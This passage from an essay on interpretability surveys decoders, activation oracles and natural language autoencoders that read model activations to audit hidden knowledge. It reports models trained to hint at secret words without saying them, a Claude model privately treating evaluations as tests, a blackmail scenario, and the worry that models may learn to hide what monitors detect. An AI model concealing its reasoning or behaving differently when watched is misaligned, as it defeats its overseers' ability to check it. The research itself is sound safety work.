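| Injected concepts, where the team added a direction for, say, oceans to Llama's activations on the message "Hi." | The concept | Better than LatentQA and than asking Llama |

Training on more data generally helped. The decoder's predictions of web text improved throughout training, and the 16-concept version revealed few of the secret hints until it had trained on 72 million tokens. But the concepts stopped becoming easier to interpret at around 72 to 144 million tokens, and the features of sparse autoencoders that used 50 per token eventually became easier to interpret than the concepts.

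### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, did not use the list of concepts. An activation oracle is a copy of a model that researchers train to answer questions about the original's activations. They insert those activations directly into the oracle's computation. The team used about a million training examples of three kinds: questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of up to 20 tokens before or after the recorded activations. Adding more kinds of example usually improved the results.

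One test used models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracles named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On three of four such auditing tasks, the oracles did at least as well as every other method tested, including those that only prompt the model.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that an oracle doesn't show how it reached its answer and often gives wrong guesses with no sign of uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test of published oracles on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

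### Natural language autoencoders

A person using an oracle has to know what to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed this requirement by training two models together. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a few short paragraphs of English, and the reconstructor has to recover h from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards both for making the reconstruction ĥ close to h. The team measures success by the fraction of variance explained,

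1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A value of 0.7 means that the squared error is 30 per cent of what it would be if the reconstructor always guessed the average. The team's systems for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The team therefore first trained both models on summaries written by another Claude model, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. This kept the explanations readable, but they started out as imitations of Claude's guesses.

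The team also checked whether the explanations were a private code between the two models. Paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian well before the answer began, as if the model had classified the user as a native Russian speaker. The team therefore suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

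### Does the decoder read the activations?

A decoder can give the right answer without revealing anything about the model's processing. In the secret-hint test, Llama's prompt mentioned a "top-secret shortcut". A decoder that recovered those words from the activations could infer from them alone that Llama had used the hint, without detecting any use of it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this problem text inversion and says it makes oracles hard to evaluate.

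One control is to ask an oracle about something that is not in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 fictional people, recorded the models' activations on prompts that contained only a name, such as "My name is Maria Silva", and asked oracles for facts such as Maria's favourite food. The oracles for three open models answered about 14 per cent of these questions correctly, compared with 5 per cent without oracle training, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35 per cent. These scores are low, but they show that the oracles recovered some information that was present only in the models' weights.

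Another control keeps the text the same and changes the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) did this with three versions of one model, each trained to hint at a different secret word. The same prompt produced three different answers, which text inversion cannot explain. The test with "Hi." is similar, because the only trace of the concept was the direction the team had added.

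In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blog author's age, the native language of an essay's author or the period of a book, from either the original text or a verbaliser's descriptions of Qwen's own activations. Qwen did better with the descriptions for almost every wording of the question. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the text contained useful clues, and the verbaliser might have drawn some of the conclusions itself.

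This second problem is harder to control for. If an activation represents Dallas, a verbaliser might infer the state and write "Texas", even if the original model never made that inference. The XOR map described earlier had the same fault, since it performed a computation that the layer had not yet done. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their verbaliser could make such inferences, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports results in which explanations drew on the verbaliser's processing instead of the original model's.

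A text can identify an activation well enough for accurate reconstruction without describing it, as a number plate identifies a car. The same work cites a system, developed independently by Chalnev, whose explanations could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. Yet simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states this objection in its title.

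*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes decoders that miss particular concepts, so an auditor cannot conclude that a concept is absent just because the decoder does not mention it.

### Predicting an output and predicting an intervention

Even a decoder that uses only the activations may not have found a causal description. Suppose we train one to predict the output of the six-weight network from H1 and H2, using recordings of normal runs. One of the two values is always zero in these runs, so the rule "take the larger value" predicts every output correctly, as does the network's own rule, "add the two values". More recordings of normal runs would not distinguish the two rules, but a single intervention can. If we set the hidden values to (3, 4) by hand, the first rule predicts 4 and the network outputs 7.

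In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools that read activations help to predict the effects of changing a prompt. Their software looked for unexpected behaviour and then edited the prompt to find the cause. In one case, a model misstated a function's range, and renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changed how often it did so. A claim that an edit matters counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. AI agents that could use the activation-reading tools judged such claims no better than agents that only read the transcript.

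The activations may not contain the answer. In the six-weight network, the inputs (5, 2) and (6, 3) both give the hidden values (3, 0). Doubling the second input would change the output to 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so nobody could predict the effect from the hidden values alone. Bazzani and Mossing suggest a similar explanation for why verbalisers, early in training, stopped improving at judging whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer.

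Interventions on the activations give the verbaliser's explanations somewhat better support. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model usually rhymes with "rabbit". The verbaliser's text for the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The team changed the text to describe a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. At a sufficient strength, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the second line with "mouse" or "house", though the method worked only about half the time. A more direct test, in which the team replaced the activation with the reconstruction from the edited text, failed to change Opus 4.6's rhyme. The same replacement worked in Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

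Interventions also give some support to Transluce's decoder. Llama often wrongly answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When Huang and colleagues asked the decoder what else Llama was considering, about 30 per cent of its answers mentioned dates or times. Concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90 per cent of cases. Suppressing units related to dates had corrected the mistake in earlier experiments, which is good reason to think that dates play a part in causing it.

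The evidence is weaker for another of the decoder's explanations, that Llama refuses harmful requests partly because of legal liability. A concept related to legal matters was highly active in 48 of 50 refusals. But the concept's label also covers full stops and references to future events, and the team did not show that suppressing the concept would change a refusal.

In these cases, a decoder supplied a hypothesis about one variable, and researchers needed other experiments to test it. A causal description would also have to include how its variables combine and the domain over which it holds.

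### Has the opacity moved into the second model?

Huang and colleagues argue that an assistant that succeeds at a task such as predicting behaviour must have learned something true about the model's internal structure, so that "its competence implies understanding". This is plausible if "something true" can be as simple as the rule that takes the larger of H1 and H2. But the assistant stores whatever it has learned in its own weights, and Transluce's decoder has another 8 billion weights that nobody has explained.

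A person can learn something from the list of 16 concepts, which limits what the decoder can use. However, the labels can be hard to interpret. In one example, Llama assumed that its user was a man, and the relevant concepts were labelled with the names "Jeff" and "Luis".

An opaque verbaliser can still provide useful leads, as it did with the Russian answer. The team didn't have to trust its explanation or know how the verbaliser produced it, because they could look for the faulty training data themselves.

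Claims about what a model privately "believes" are much harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used explanations to measure how often Opus 4.6 represented a situation as a test. This measure flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. The measure fell or stayed level when the team made the prompts more realistic, as it should if it tracks the model's suspicion. But in a blackmail scenario, it was lower than the rate at which the model said it suspected a test. The team recommends using the measure only to compare situations.

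Longer training may not make explanations more reliable. The rate of false statements about the text stayed about the same as reconstruction improved. When Bazzani and Mossing rewarded accuracy throughout training, the explanations made fewer false claims but became vague. They got better results by adding this reward only in a short final stage of training.

### Ambitious, pragmatic and end-to-end interpretability

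Researchers disagree about whether to build such tools or to keep trying to understand networks directly. Leo Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse models, argues for full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares it to using a debugger, which shows a programmer what a faulty program is doing, whereas printing a few values at a time gives only hints. People who fix a problem without knowing its cause can't tell when the fix will stop working, and Gao expects future AI systems to be very different from current ones. He admits that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests he can think of and that full understanding may not be possible, but he thinks the attempt is worthwhile because success would be so valuable.

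One commenter replied that no person could hold in mind all the detail that an AI takes from the world, which is close to Lillicrap and Kording's argument. Looking up only the relevant part would not give certainty either, because the person would also have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates the answer. The backup heads in GPT-2, which take over when others are disabled, show that this difficulty is real. The commenter's argument is persuasive against certainty, but an uncertain explanation can still rule out many mistakes. Another commenter asked whether every small region of inputs might have its own explanation, even if no single explanation covers them all. If so, a full description would be a collection of local ones.

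The pragmatic approach, Neel Nanda's proposal to judge methods by practical test tasks, does not depend on a full mapping. If a probe reliably detects deception, for instance, developers can use it even if nobody can explain the rest of the model. Such tests also expose weak tools, as the experiments with edited prompts did. However, a tool may fail outside its tests, and a commenter on Gao's essay warned that developers who rely on a tool's signal may encourage models to hide what it detects.

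Jacob Steinhardt, who co-created Predictive Concept Decoders, thinks end-to-end training can serve both full understanding and practical use. An assistant would eventually have to understand a model completely to predict its behaviour as well as possible, and people could ask the assistant practical questions and check many of its answers. On this view, a full mapping may be achievable without any person needing to know all of it. Steinhardt values sparse lists of concepts because people can inspect them, but he would also accept other formats, such as logical formulas.

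This argument works only if the prediction task includes interventions, because training only on normal runs would not push an assistant to learn that the six-weight network adds its hidden values. Full access lets researchers generate many such tasks. For example, Huang and colleagues propose rewarding an assistant for finding units whose ablation changes a specified behaviour. Some early evidence suggests that training on experiments helps. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* reports that models trained to predict how edits to a prompt would change their behaviour also improved substantially in settings the training did not cover.

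But even perfect prediction of every intervention would not guarantee a simpler description. The decoder starts as a copy of the model it describes, so with enough information about the input, it could in principle predict an intervention's result by running the same computation. Only a restriction such as the 16-concept list forces it to use a shorter description. Removing that restriction more than tripled the decoder's success rate on one of the three kinds of jailbreak that Transluce tested.
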